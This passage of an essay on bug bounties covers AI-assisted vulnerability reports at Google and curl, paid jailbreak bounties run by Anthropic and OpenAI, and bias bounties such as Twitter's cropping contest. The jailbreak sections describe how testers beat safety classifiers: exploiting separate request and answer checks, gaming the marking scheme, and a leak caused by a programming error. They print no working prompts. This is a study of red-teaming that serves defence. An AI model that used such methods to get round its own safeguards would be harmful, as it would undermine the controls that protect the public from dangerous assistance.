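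Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as saying in its announcement that AI had made it much easier to use a test case to find a flaw's cause, propose a fix and look for similar flaws. Google could now do that part of a bug hunter's work itself, so it preferred a short report with a demonstration to a long analysis.

In the earlier model of a lone hunter, the best reward also falls when searching gets cheaper. When a search costs $50 an hour, a developer that would lose $1 million from an undiscovered flaw does best to offer $75,500. If AI tools reduce the cost to $5 an hour, the best offer falls to about $22,900, yet the hunter searches more thoroughly and the remaining risk drops from 6.6 to 2.2 per cent. But this applies only to flaws that the tools make cheaper to find, and the lower reward could deter hunters from looking for difficult ones.

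On 13 October Google reversed part of the cut. It raised the basic reward for memory corruption from $500 to $2,000, as Gangwar reported in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (2026). The new rates depend on how much control the hunter can demonstrate. In the more privileged parts of Chrome, a hunter gets $4,000 for a crash or for reading chosen parts of memory, and up to $20,000 for writing to them. Google also brought back a $2,000 bonus for building new fuzzing tools. It applied the new rates to any report sent after 30 April that was still in its queue, so some hunters may have been waiting more than five months.

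That same week, Google paid a record $250,000 to the security firm XBOW, whose researchers had used an OpenAI model to build a complete attack on Chrome in six days (Cubbins, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*, 2026). In November Google offered another $250,000 for design flaws in its cloud service that give an attacker full administrative control (Arghire, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*, 2026). As in 2024, Google was concentrating its money on the most serious flaws. AI has widened the gap between rewards for these flaws and rewards for routine ones, which now take so little work to find.

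### Ways to keep false reports out

Every way of reducing false reports puts some genuine hunters off too.

| Remedy | What a hunter needs | Whom it tends to shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Required proof | A script or program that triggers the flaw | People who notice a design flaw, or a rare failure they cannot repeat on demand |
| Suggested patch | A working repair | People who can attack a program but do not know its code, or cannot see it |
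| Reputation threshold | A record of valid reports | Newcomers, including very good ones |
| Entry fee | Money to put at risk | People with little money or no easy way to send it |
| Automated triage | A report that a model judges plausible | People with unusual finds or unclear writing |
| Invitation only | An invitation | Everyone the developer has not heard of |

Requiring proof shifts work from the developer to the hunter. curl's team needs a reproducer, a script that triggers the flaw, to check a report and to test the repair. If the hunter doesn't supply one, someone on the team has to write it. The hunter also has to run the script, which should expose an invented flaw before anyone else wastes time on it.

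Models have become good at writing reproducers, though, and a working reproducer does not prove that the flaw matters. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that searches important open-source software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers. The curl team agreed that 41 were real problems of some kind, but it accepted only five (11 per cent of the 45) as vulnerabilities and classed the other 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg noted that the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so it would have accepted somewhat more of these reports a year earlier.

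Google's open-source bounty had already tried this remedy. CSO Online (2026) reported that in March 2026 the program began to require stronger evidence for certain tiers of software, such as a reproduction in Google's own fuzzing service or a patch the project had already accepted. Six months later it stopped taking product reports. The stricter rule may have helped where it applied, but it did not solve the problem.

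Machines can test a patch in a way they can't test a written claim. Any change that outsiders propose to curl's code goes through about 200 automatic checks before a person has to look at it. Stenberg says this is why junk patches have troubled the project less than junk reports. But a patch can pass the checks and still be wrong. Some of the patches from the OSS Scanner were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to write the repair. One patch would have replaced correct code with the vulnerability it claimed to remove.

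Reputation scores do little to stop bad reports unless programs set a strict minimum. HackerOne lowers a user's score after a bad report, but Stenberg pointed out that a new user can open another account the following week. A minimum score would stop that, but it would also exclude people with no record. Most of curl's reports come from first-time reporters to the project, and much of the growth in Google's finds after its 2024 reward increase came from a few productive newcomers. A developer could instead give new hunters a small quota of reports and raise it as they prove reliable. This would limit the damage from each account, but someone could still open many accounts.

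Entry fees make weak reports less worthwhile to send. If a report takes almost no effort to write and the reward is $1,220, sending one with a 5 per cent chance of success is worth about $61. A fee of $65, which the developer returns if the report is valid, would make that a losing bet. Discouraging everyone whose chance was below 15 per cent would take a fee of about $215, which is a lot to ask of a hunter in a poor country.

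A refundable fee also requires a lot of trust in a developer that decides for itself whether a report is valid. The bounty hunters in Akgul and colleagues' survey already complained about disputed gradings, and a developer that kept the fee for each rejected report would have one more reason to reject. Stenberg turned the idea down because international payments and refunds would create work and some people with genuine finds would not report them. A project that has stopped paying rewards would also be charging volunteers to help.

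Automated triage can save a lot of time even if it is not especially accurate. Suppose a developer receives 100 reports, five of them real, and uses a model that wrongly rejects one real report in ten and wrongly accepts one false report in ten. On average, the model passes on 14 reports, about a third of them real. Staff then have 86 per cent fewer reports to check, but they miss an average of one real flaw for every 200 reports received. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which flaws the model rejects. If it tends to reject unfamiliar ones, the developer loses the reports it most needed from outsiders.

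Models' severity ratings have not been very reliable at curl. In May 2026 somebody with access to Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's strongest model, used it to scan curl's code. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and the rest of the team spent several hours checking them and agreed that one was a vulnerability. Rejecting a report doesn't always end the work. When curl refused to list a bug in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, one hunter appealed to the organisation that runs the catalogue. Over four months the organisation asked curl for its reasons three times, and then sided with curl.

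Invitation-only programmes avoid most of this by choosing the hunters in advance. In June 2025, one of Google's live hacking events, where selected researchers work together on a set of targets, led to 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards, or about $12,300 per report, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is far above the average payment in Google's main programme, but events often have special rewards, so the difference is not all due to better hunters. The developer also needs an open, unpaid address for reports to avoid turning away people like the team from GitGuardian, but that address will receive false reports too.

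curl chose a different approach in October 2026 and began to handle most reports in public. Anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity must now post it openly on GitHub, and only the more serious ones stay private. Anyone can then help to assess the report or write the repair, and companies that use curl hear about the flaw earlier. This shuts nobody out, but it gives attackers more time to use a flaw before the next release, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid. He says that hunters hardly ever understate the severity of what they have found, so few dangerous flaws should appear in public by mistake. It also reverses the usual argument for secrecy. The team judged that the help it would get from publishing was worth more than the protection it would lose.

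Of the six remedies in the table, required proof seems the best place to start. It excludes relatively few people, and those people can often find somebody to help. The requirement will probably filter out fewer reports as models get better at producing proof, and developers will then need people or machines that can judge whether a real bug is dangerous.

### When the developer can run the search itself

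Developers can use the same tools as bounty hunters. In early 2026, Google built an AI agent to look for flaws across Chrome's code. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes one flaw the agent found, which had been in the code for more than 13 years and could let an attacker read files on the user's computer. Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 stable releases combined, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that Mozilla found more than 270 flaws in Firefox with Claude Mythos.

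Outsiders are also finding serious flaws without payment. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists the fixes in Chrome 156, released in October, with the finder and reward for each. Google reported one of the six critical flaws at the top of the list. Xinyang Ge, whom one entry identifies as working at Anthropic, reported four, and OpenAI's Codex Security reported the other. None of the six earned a reward, though some less serious flaws did, including one that earned its finder $10,000.

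For the two firms that share a component, cheaper testing could remove the need for a bounty. The test cost 6 and saved each firm only 5, so neither bought it. If an AI tool did the same test for 3, either firm would gain 2 by paying for it alone. Each might still wait for the other to pay, but the test would no longer depend on an agreement between them. If checking the results cost another 3, however, the total would be 6 again and neither firm would go ahead.

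curl's free scan from Anthropic was expensive in just this way. At 1.75 hours each, checking 45 claims would take about 79 hours, or 16 for each confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg wrote that it might be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. A developer that runs its own search at least decides when the results arrive. It can also check them in order of severity and stop when the rest look unimportant, while a developer with a bounty has promised to look at whatever comes in.

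A search by the developer also leaves a record, which a bounty seldom does. The Mythos report on curl listed the parts of the code it covered, including the part that handles HTTP/2, a common way of exchanging web data, and reported no memory errors anywhere. Four months later, Luna Tong at Anthropic used the OSS Scanner to find a memory error in curl's HTTP/2 code that could, under rare conditions, let a hostile server run its own program on the user's machine. Stenberg called it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. If the flaw was already there in May, the detailed record had given false reassurance. As with the fuzzers discussed earlier, a search that finds nothing is mostly evidence about the kinds of flaws it is good at finding.

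This is a reason to want several searchers who work differently. A bounty can attract them, but this advantage shrinks if they all use the same few models. Stenberg noticed that curl was receiving detailed duplicates too alike for people to have written them separately. When many people can find a flaw with the same tool, one of them will probably report it soon with or without a reward, so the developer gains little by paying. But attackers can find it just as easily, so the developer has less time to repair it. Google was testing two Chrome security releases a week, up from one, because AI helps attackers use a published repair to work out the flaw it removes.

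Paying outsiders to find ordinary flaws therefore looks less necessary than it did, as long as the developer is willing to run the tools and has people to check the results. It is too early to say how long unpaid reports will keep coming. Some come from AI companies with a new product to demonstrate, and others from people who want credit for a find, which will count for less as more people earn it. Google evidently still thinks a large reward is worth offering for harder attacks, like the one XBOW spent six days building. A bounty also rewards outsiders for finding failures that a developer would rather not look for. Even with cheap tools, a developer may avoid a test because of the bad publicity that can follow it.

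## Can a bounty show whether an AI model's safeguards hold?

AI models should refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a biological weapon, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways around these refusals. A developer has an obvious reason not to test its own model's refusals too hard. Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, now pay outsiders to find jailbreaks.

The two companies first had to decide which failures to pay for. A browser that lets a stranger read the user's files is clearly faulty, but it is harder to say whether a model is faulty when it gives away one step out of twenty in a dangerous procedure, or a fact that is in any textbook. A developer that paid for every bad answer would pay for many that made nobody more dangerous. Both therefore offer their largest rewards for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer a wide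 range of requests it should refuse.

### Why a single bad answer earns little

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains this choice by considering what somebody without scientific training would need from a model. That person can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the answers must be reliable. The work takes many steps, so the model must help with nearly all of them in enough detail to follow. A universal jailbreak provides this, unlike one that works on a single question, because it in effect turns the model into one without safeguards.

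Suppose a dangerous process has ten steps, and an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a usable answer about each one. The chance of getting all ten is then about 0.6 per cent. If the chance for each step rises to 95 per cent, the chance of getting all ten rises to about 60 per cent. Sharma and colleagues use a calculation of this kind, with some credit for partial answers, but call it illustrative. It treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and an attacker who is missing one step might look it up elsewhere or get it with a different jailbreak.

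Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a technique that got answers to only some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. Anthropic did pay for partial success, with larger payments for more questions answered, but in later rounds it shifted money from the less universal jailbreaks to the most universal ones.

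### Ten questions and a pass mark

Anthropic's first test of this kind used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues asked a version of the model without safeguards each question and turned the key points of its answers into a marking scheme. Another model then used the scheme to mark the answers in each hunter's report. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safeguards, and a jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions to count as universal.

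Nobody can directly observe whether a safeguard will prevent a future attack, but people can check whether a jailbreak produced ten answers that scored above a stated mark. A fixed test also reduces the kind of triage that overwhelmed curl, because a machine can do much of the marking. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that bounty hunters sent better reports when they had practice questions and marking schemes.

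A bounty's result depends on the questions and the marking. In the first test, more than 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so an easier set of questions might well have produced a winner. The best-scoring reports mostly exploited the marking scheme instead of defeating the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues believe many of those answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

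### Anthropic's first bounty

In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in a high-risk area such as weapons or cybersecurity. Anthropic already had an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. The new bounty targeted safeguards that the company had not yet released, called Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate models that read what users ask and what the main model answers, and block anything that breaks a written list of rules.

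Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants, choosing them by experience, available time and ethical judgement. Sharma and colleagues counted as active the 183 who sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They estimated from usage logs and a survey that participants spent a total of 4,720 hours searching, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the estimate may be too high because it relies on hours that participants reported themselves.

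None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five, and the most successful hunter passed on six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of searching.

The attack in one report, which at first seemed to win the bounty, had worked because of a programming error that let a little more text through after the classifier was triggered. The hunters had found a fault in a part of the system that nobody had asked them to test, as outsiders often do with ordinary software.

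The main weakness of the result is that the system was unusable because it refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude website. Nobody could win a bounty against a model that refused everything, so the results of a safeguard test need to include how many harmless requests the safeguards block.

### The public test of February 2025

Anthropic then ran a public test from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons and, at first, no prize. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

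According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline universal, and paid the four $55,000 in total, including two prizes it had not promised.

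The safeguards therefore failed the test, but Anthropic points out that its rules made attacks easier. Participants learned at once from an automatic marker whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to know. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and close the gaps they found. The marker also made some mistakes and left about 1 per cent of submissions unmarked, though the company calculated that corrections would have changed the outcome for only 0.26 per cent.

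### What later rounds found and what Anthropic changed

In May 2025 Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 for a test of updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It invited earlier participants back and took new applications (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). On 22 May it moved all the participants to another programme, for its new model, Claude Opus 4.

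Cunningham and colleagues published results for four designs, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it passed on more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One check on the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
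| Quick check, then a careful one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Quick check of the model's internal signals, then a careful one | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The four universal jailbreaks in the oldest design took their finders 27 hours on average. Attackers had been exploiting the use of separate classifiers for the request and the answer, so Anthropic replaced them with a single classifier that reads both together. The one universal jailbreak found against that design took 100 hours. But the new classifier took 50 per cent more computing to run, which led to the two-stage designs, where a check that needs little computing screens everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the latest design adds about 1 per cent to computing. In a month of real traffic, that design refused 0.05 per cent of queries.

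This is a clear case of a developer learning from failures it paid people to find. The evidence that each new design was safer than the one before is weaker. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about a third of the time, so the latest design might have had no winner even if it were no safer than the oldest. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs taken together, which had eight high-risk jailbreaks where the old rate would have produced about 19. Even that comparison is rough, because Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between designs, and one hunter's queries are not independent trials.

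Anthropic now runs a continuing programme. In May 2026 the terms in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offered up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. People may apply at any time, and those accepted get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with the current classifiers. The scope has narrowed since 2024 from hacking and several kinds of weapon to biological threats, although Anthropic sometimes runs other tests within the programme. Anthropic also reserves the right to decide, by its own criteria, what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information. Netscape's hunters also depended on the company's judgement in 1995, but hunters in Anthropic's programme at least see the questions first.

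### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI started in July 2025 with a bounty on ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several different prompts. OpenAI invited trusted testers and took applications from others, who each had to submit a 150-word plan. For the next round, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept the same rewards but also required a winning prompt to avoid setting off the company's moderation system.

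| Announced | Model | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in one desktop application | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not stated | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions from ten to five, which by itself makes a bounty easier to win. A technique that succeeds on each question 80 per cent of the time would succeed on all ten in about 11 per cent of attempts, and on all five in about 33 per cent. The five questions may have been harder, however. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward.

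OpenAI appears to have published no results from any of these rounds. Its announcements omit how many people took part, how long they searched and whether anyone won. The doubled reward is weak evidence of whether anyone won, because a developer might raise its offer when nobody has won or when a more capable model has made a jailbreak more dangerous.

### What a bounty without a winner shows

Anthropic's logged hours make a lack of winners easier to interpret than silence from an ordinary bounty. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfect, so a universal jailbreak probably exists for any model, and the useful question is how long it takes to find. If the average is $\tau$ hours, and each hour of searching is as likely to succeed as any other, the chance that $H$ hours go by without a find is

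$$P(\text{no winner})=e^{-H/\tau}$$

That chance drops below 5 per cent when $\tau$ is less than about a third of $H$. Three thousand hours of searching without success are therefore good evidence that a universal jailbreak takes more than 1,000 hours on average to find. The table applies this reasoning to four tests, adjusting it for the one that had a winner.

| Test | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | The average search probably takes more than |
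|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty, 2024 | 4,720 | None | 1,600 hours |
| Public test, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 780 hours |
| Latest design in Cunningham and colleagues | 1,736 | None | 580 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 1,000 | None | 330 hours |

More people searched for longer in the public test, so it supports a stronger claim about its safeguards than the two later tests do, even though it had a winner and they did not. If the borderline jailbreak also counts as universal, the figure falls from 780 to about 590 hours, which is still slightly above the figures for the later tests. No such figure can be calculated for OpenAI's bounties.

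These figures are probably too generous. If hunters soon run out of ideas, as Maillart and colleagues concluded from ordinary bounties, the later hours in a test are worth less than the early ones. Some logged activity may also not be searching. Cunningham and colleagues left out queries from anyone the classifiers refused 5 per cent of the time or less, because some people seemed to be using their free access for other things.

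The size of the reward also limits what a bounty can show. Under the earlier stopping rule, a hunter who values an hour at $50 and is sure that a universal jailbreak exists will start looking for it at $15,000 only if the average search is shorter than 300 hours. The limit is 700 hours at $35,000 and 1,000 hours at $50,000. Hunters who enjoy the work will accept longer searches, and the low pay per hour in the first bounty suggests that many did. But a group prepared to spend $1 million on an attack could buy 20,000 hours at the same rate, and no reward now on offer would get hunters to test a safeguard that thoroughly. OpenAI offers much more for exceptional security flaws than for universal jailbreaks, and in November 2026 it raised its top reward for such flaws to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*).

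Who takes part in a bounty matters at least as much as the money. Participants in Anthropic's bounty sent 569,000 queries to the first two-stage design and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. This is the best available evidence on what we can learn from a bounty that nobody wins, and it suggests that such a bounty mostly measures how well the safeguards hold up against the people who took part.

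The case of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, supports the same conclusion. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak, only two that worked on particular tasks. In Anthropic's own automated tests, on mostly simple hacking tasks, 5.4 per cent of attacks succeeded.

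Within days of the release, a hacker announced a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real one. Soon afterwards, a reported jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Universal jailbreaks may have been hard to find, as the bounty suggested, but Anthropic and the government could not predict from that result what would happen once far more people could try.

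A fixed set of questions is also harder to write for hacking than for biological weapons. A model should refuse anyone who asks for detailed help with a biological weapon, but security professionals break into systems as part of their jobs. Anthropic lists penetration testing and bug-bounty work among the activities it expected Fable 5 to block until the company could limit access to people it trusts. The same answer can be harmless for one user and dangerous for another, so graders can't tell from the answer alone whether the safeguards failed.

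### Which developers pay

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared the arrangements of seven developers. It credited only Anthropic with a bounty for universal jailbreaks. For OpenAI it listed only a scheme that had given safety researchers early access to models, with no payments announced. OpenAI opened applications for its first biology bounty that same month.

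| Developer | Pays for universal jailbreaks? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, up to $35,000, for biology | May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Yes, $50,000, for biology | July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | No. It paid for some attacks on models, such as extracting training data, but excluded jailbreaks | July 2025 |
| Meta | No. Its bounty covered privacy and security flaws | July 2025 |
| DeepSeek, xAI, Zhipu AI | No | July 2025 |

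The entries for the last five developers may be out of date. A developer without a bounty may still test its own safeguards or hire others to do so, but anyone who finds a universal jailbreak in its model can't expect to be paid for reporting it. Even the two developers that now pay for such reports concentrate on one subject. OpenAI also has a public bounty for other kinds of misuse, which it announced in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

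### Vetting and secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who may take part in their continuing programmes and require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers all jailbreaks, including repaired ones, the questions, the details of its safeguards and the names of other participants. Participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they belong to it, while Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's agreements for its earlier rounds covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

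There are good reasons to limit these bounties to a small, vetted group. A successful hunter has detailed answers to dangerous questions and a method for getting more. If the hunter publishes the method, people with no skill can copy it the same day. The developer may need weeks to retrain a classifier, and the repair may not stop a slightly different version of the method. Vetting makes the programme less likely to give a would-be attacker free access and practice. In 2025, Anthropic gave the more practical reason that a small group let it respond to reports quickly.

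The danger depends partly on the test, however. For the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues chose questions whose answers would not themselves be hazardous. The later public test was open to anyone and still produced useful results. Afterwards Anthropic named the winners and described in general terms how they had succeeded. A developer can easily justify keeping a working method secret, but doesn't have to vet every hunter or withhold the results.

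Vetting participants reduces how much searching a developer gets from a bounty. Anthropic turned away about half of the applicants to its first bounty, and fewer than half of those it invited became active. Its public test drew 339 participants in a week, nearly twice as many as had been active in two months of the private one. Selecting people by their record can also keep out newcomers like the few who were very productive for Google.

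A closed programme can also leave outsiders with no way to report what they find. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a security researcher's complaint that the company did not answer emails about jailbreaks that still worked. The researcher and colleagues at a software security institute had described several in July. This is only the researcher's account. Anthropic's terms present the programme as a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public, but people must apply to join it.

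Secrecy also keeps rivals from learning about a technique that may work on their models too. Cunningham and colleagues did publish the general weaknesses that testers had found and the redesign that followed, so other developers could learn from Anthropic's bounty. But Anthropic decided what to publish and when. A company that had done badly could publish nothing, and its customers would not know whether anyone had ever won its bounty.

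Most of what customers and rivals need to know would not help an attacker. A developer could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent, the reward, the pass mark, the number of winners and the time taken to fix each weakness without describing a jailbreak. Anthropic has published most of these figures for several tests.

OpenAI has allowed something similar outside its bounties. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes SecureBio's tests of the model for OpenAI before its release in November. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused one set of biology requests. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio published an account of the weakness and the fix on 2 December, about two weeks after the release.

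## Can bounties find bias and other harms that are not security holes?

Bias is harder to turn into a test than a universal jailbreak, for which a developer offering a bounty can set the questions and the pass mark before anyone starts. A security hole lets somebody do what a product's rules forbid, so one working demonstration usually proves it. But bias is a pattern across many cases, and people disagree about what a fair pattern would look like.

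Suppose a program crops photographs to fit a small space and can keep only one face when there are two. A user tests it on ten photographs, each showing a light-skinned and a dark-skinned person, and it keeps the lighter face eight times. A program that chose at random would keep the lighter face at least that often about 5 per cent of the time. If a thousand users each tested such a program on ten photographs, about 55 would get a result like this by luck, and they would be the most likely to post it. To have a good chance of detecting a program that keeps the lighter face 55 per cent of the time, a user would need nearly 800 photographs.

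Even an exact measurement doesn't settle what the figure should be. Suppose a model recommends officers for promotion from a list that is 80 per cent men, and 80 per cent of its picks are men. Its picks match the list, but they also carry forward whatever made the list so uneven. Hunters can't know whether to report this until somebody chooses a standard, and the developer has an interest in choosing a lenient one.

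### Twitter's image-cropping contest

In 2020 Miles Brundage and many co-authors proposed bounties for bias and safety problems as one way to check developers' claims about their AI systems. According to the summary in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), an organiser would have to decide how much to pay for each level of severity, how to collect and assess reports, when to disclose problems and how to fix them. It would also need a convenient way for people to report bias, and rules that didn't reward bad behaviour. Brundage and his co-authors thought bounties would bring more scrutiny but could not show on their own that a system was trustworthy.

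Twitter tried the idea a year later on a program much like the one in the example. The company had trained a "saliency" model on records of where people look, and used it to crop pictures around the point it predicted would be most eye-catching. In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, tweeted that the program favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. Users spent the weekend testing it on people of different races, genders and ages, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). Twitter's researchers then confirmed that the model did not treat everyone equally, and in May 2021 the company began to show ordinary photographs uncropped on phones.

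Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) opened the model and the cropping code to outsiders from 30 July to 6 August. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter. Entrants had to go beyond what Twitter's researchers had already published, explain why the harm mattered, and supply code that reproduced their results. Four judges scored the entries. The results below are from Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*.

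| Prize | Amount | What the entry showed |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,500 | The model preferred slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces |
| Second | $1,000 | In group photographs, it rarely chose people with white hair |
| Third | $500 | In memes, it favoured English over Arabic script |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | $1,000 | Adding a simple border to a picture prevented the cropping |

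The winner altered faces to see which changes made the model more likely to keep them. This avoids much of the difficulty of comparing photographs of different people, which also vary in lighting, clothes and expression.

The contest is unusually good evidence that outsiders find what insiders miss. With browsers, nobody could tell what the developer's staff would have found on their own, but Twitter's researchers had already published a study, which concentrated on race and gender. Within a week, outsiders added age, disability, language and several other kinds of bias. Kayser-Bril reports in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that Kendra Clarke of Twitter's ethics team said finding them all would have taken the team a year. Kayser-Bril put the $7,000 in prizes at about two weeks of a software engineer's wages. At that rate, a year of even one engineer's time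 would have cost about $182,000.

Twitter got such a low price partly because about 25 of the 30 or so entrants earned nothing. Kayser-Bril also thought the winners did badly, and compared their average of $1,400 with more than $10,000 for a security flaw. The $10,000 figure looks much too high for a typical bounty. Google's main programme was paying an average of $1,507 before its 2024 increase, so Twitter's winners did about as well as Google's hunters. But Google pays for every new flaw that qualifies, while Twitter's contest paid only the best five entries.

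The contest probably prevented little harm on Twitter itself, because the company had already begun to withdraw the model. Twitter told ZDNet that it had mostly removed the model (*Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues*). Other developers may have gained more, because Twitter concluded that the model had learned many of its biases from public eye-tracking data and pointed out that others who used the same data could check their own products. Few other developers have deliberately passed on the bad news from a bounty to firms with the same component.

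### What the rubric rewarded

Twitter found the scoring rubric the hardest part of the contest to design. It had to be specific enough to compare entries, yet broad enough to cover harms that nobody at Twitter had thought of. Each kind of harm earned base points, with more for stereotyping than for damage to someone's reputation. Harms from ordinary pictures earned more than harms that required doctored ones. The judges then adjusted the base points for factors such as the harm's severity, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence.

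In *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Verő shows how an entrant could apply this. Verő used photographs of homes and possessions from around the world, labelled by family income, and gave the model pairs of pictures, one from a poor household and one from a rich one. In pictures of rooms, the model tended to choose the poorer household, apparently because it favoured clutter. In pictures of objects, it tended to choose the richer household, whose things were shinier and had more logos.

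Verő claimed four kinds of harm: stereotyping (20 points), erasure (15), under-representation (20) and damage to reputation (8). The multipliers were 1.2 for damage, 1.3 each for the number of people affected and the likelihood of harm, 1.0 for justification and 1.5 for clarity. Verő added the multipliers together:

$$(20+15+20+8)\times(1.2+1.3+1.3+1.0+1.5)=63\times 6.3=396.9$$

The same finding would have scored 126 if Verő had labeled it only as stereotyping. The number of labels an entrant could attach to a result therefore affected the score more than any multiplier did. A careful judge might have rejected some of the labels, but Twitter did not publish the winners' scores, so outsiders can't tell how the judges used the rubric.

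The Algorithmic Justice League, a US organisation that studies harms from AI, criticised this secrecy in a 2022 report by Josh Kenway, Camille François and others. It also objected that extra points for the number of people affected would discourage entrants from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. The effect is modest in Verő's calculation, where lowering that multiplier from 1.3 to 1.0 reduces the score from 397 to 378. But the objection would be serious in a contest that multiplied the factors together or paid in proportion to the number of people harmed. The League also noted that the users who first exposed the problem, in 2020, received no reward or recognition.

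### The contests that followed

Twitter has not run another public bias bounty. Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024 and found no other company that had run one on its own AI product. The market research firm Forrester had predicted that many large companies would offer such bounties in 2022. Some of the people behind Twitter's contest went on to found Bias Buccaneers, which offered $16,000 in 2022 for programs that could label computer-generated faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age. Kucenko and colleagues found no published results from that contest.

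The US Department of Defense opened a bias bounty on 29 January 2024, with $24,000 in prizes. Participants had to find plausible military uses in which an open-source chatbot favoured or discriminated against a group that federal law protects. Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reports that the rules used the legal definition of bias, a disproportionate impact on a protected class. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings each won $250 and a place in the main contest, where the top three won $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000.

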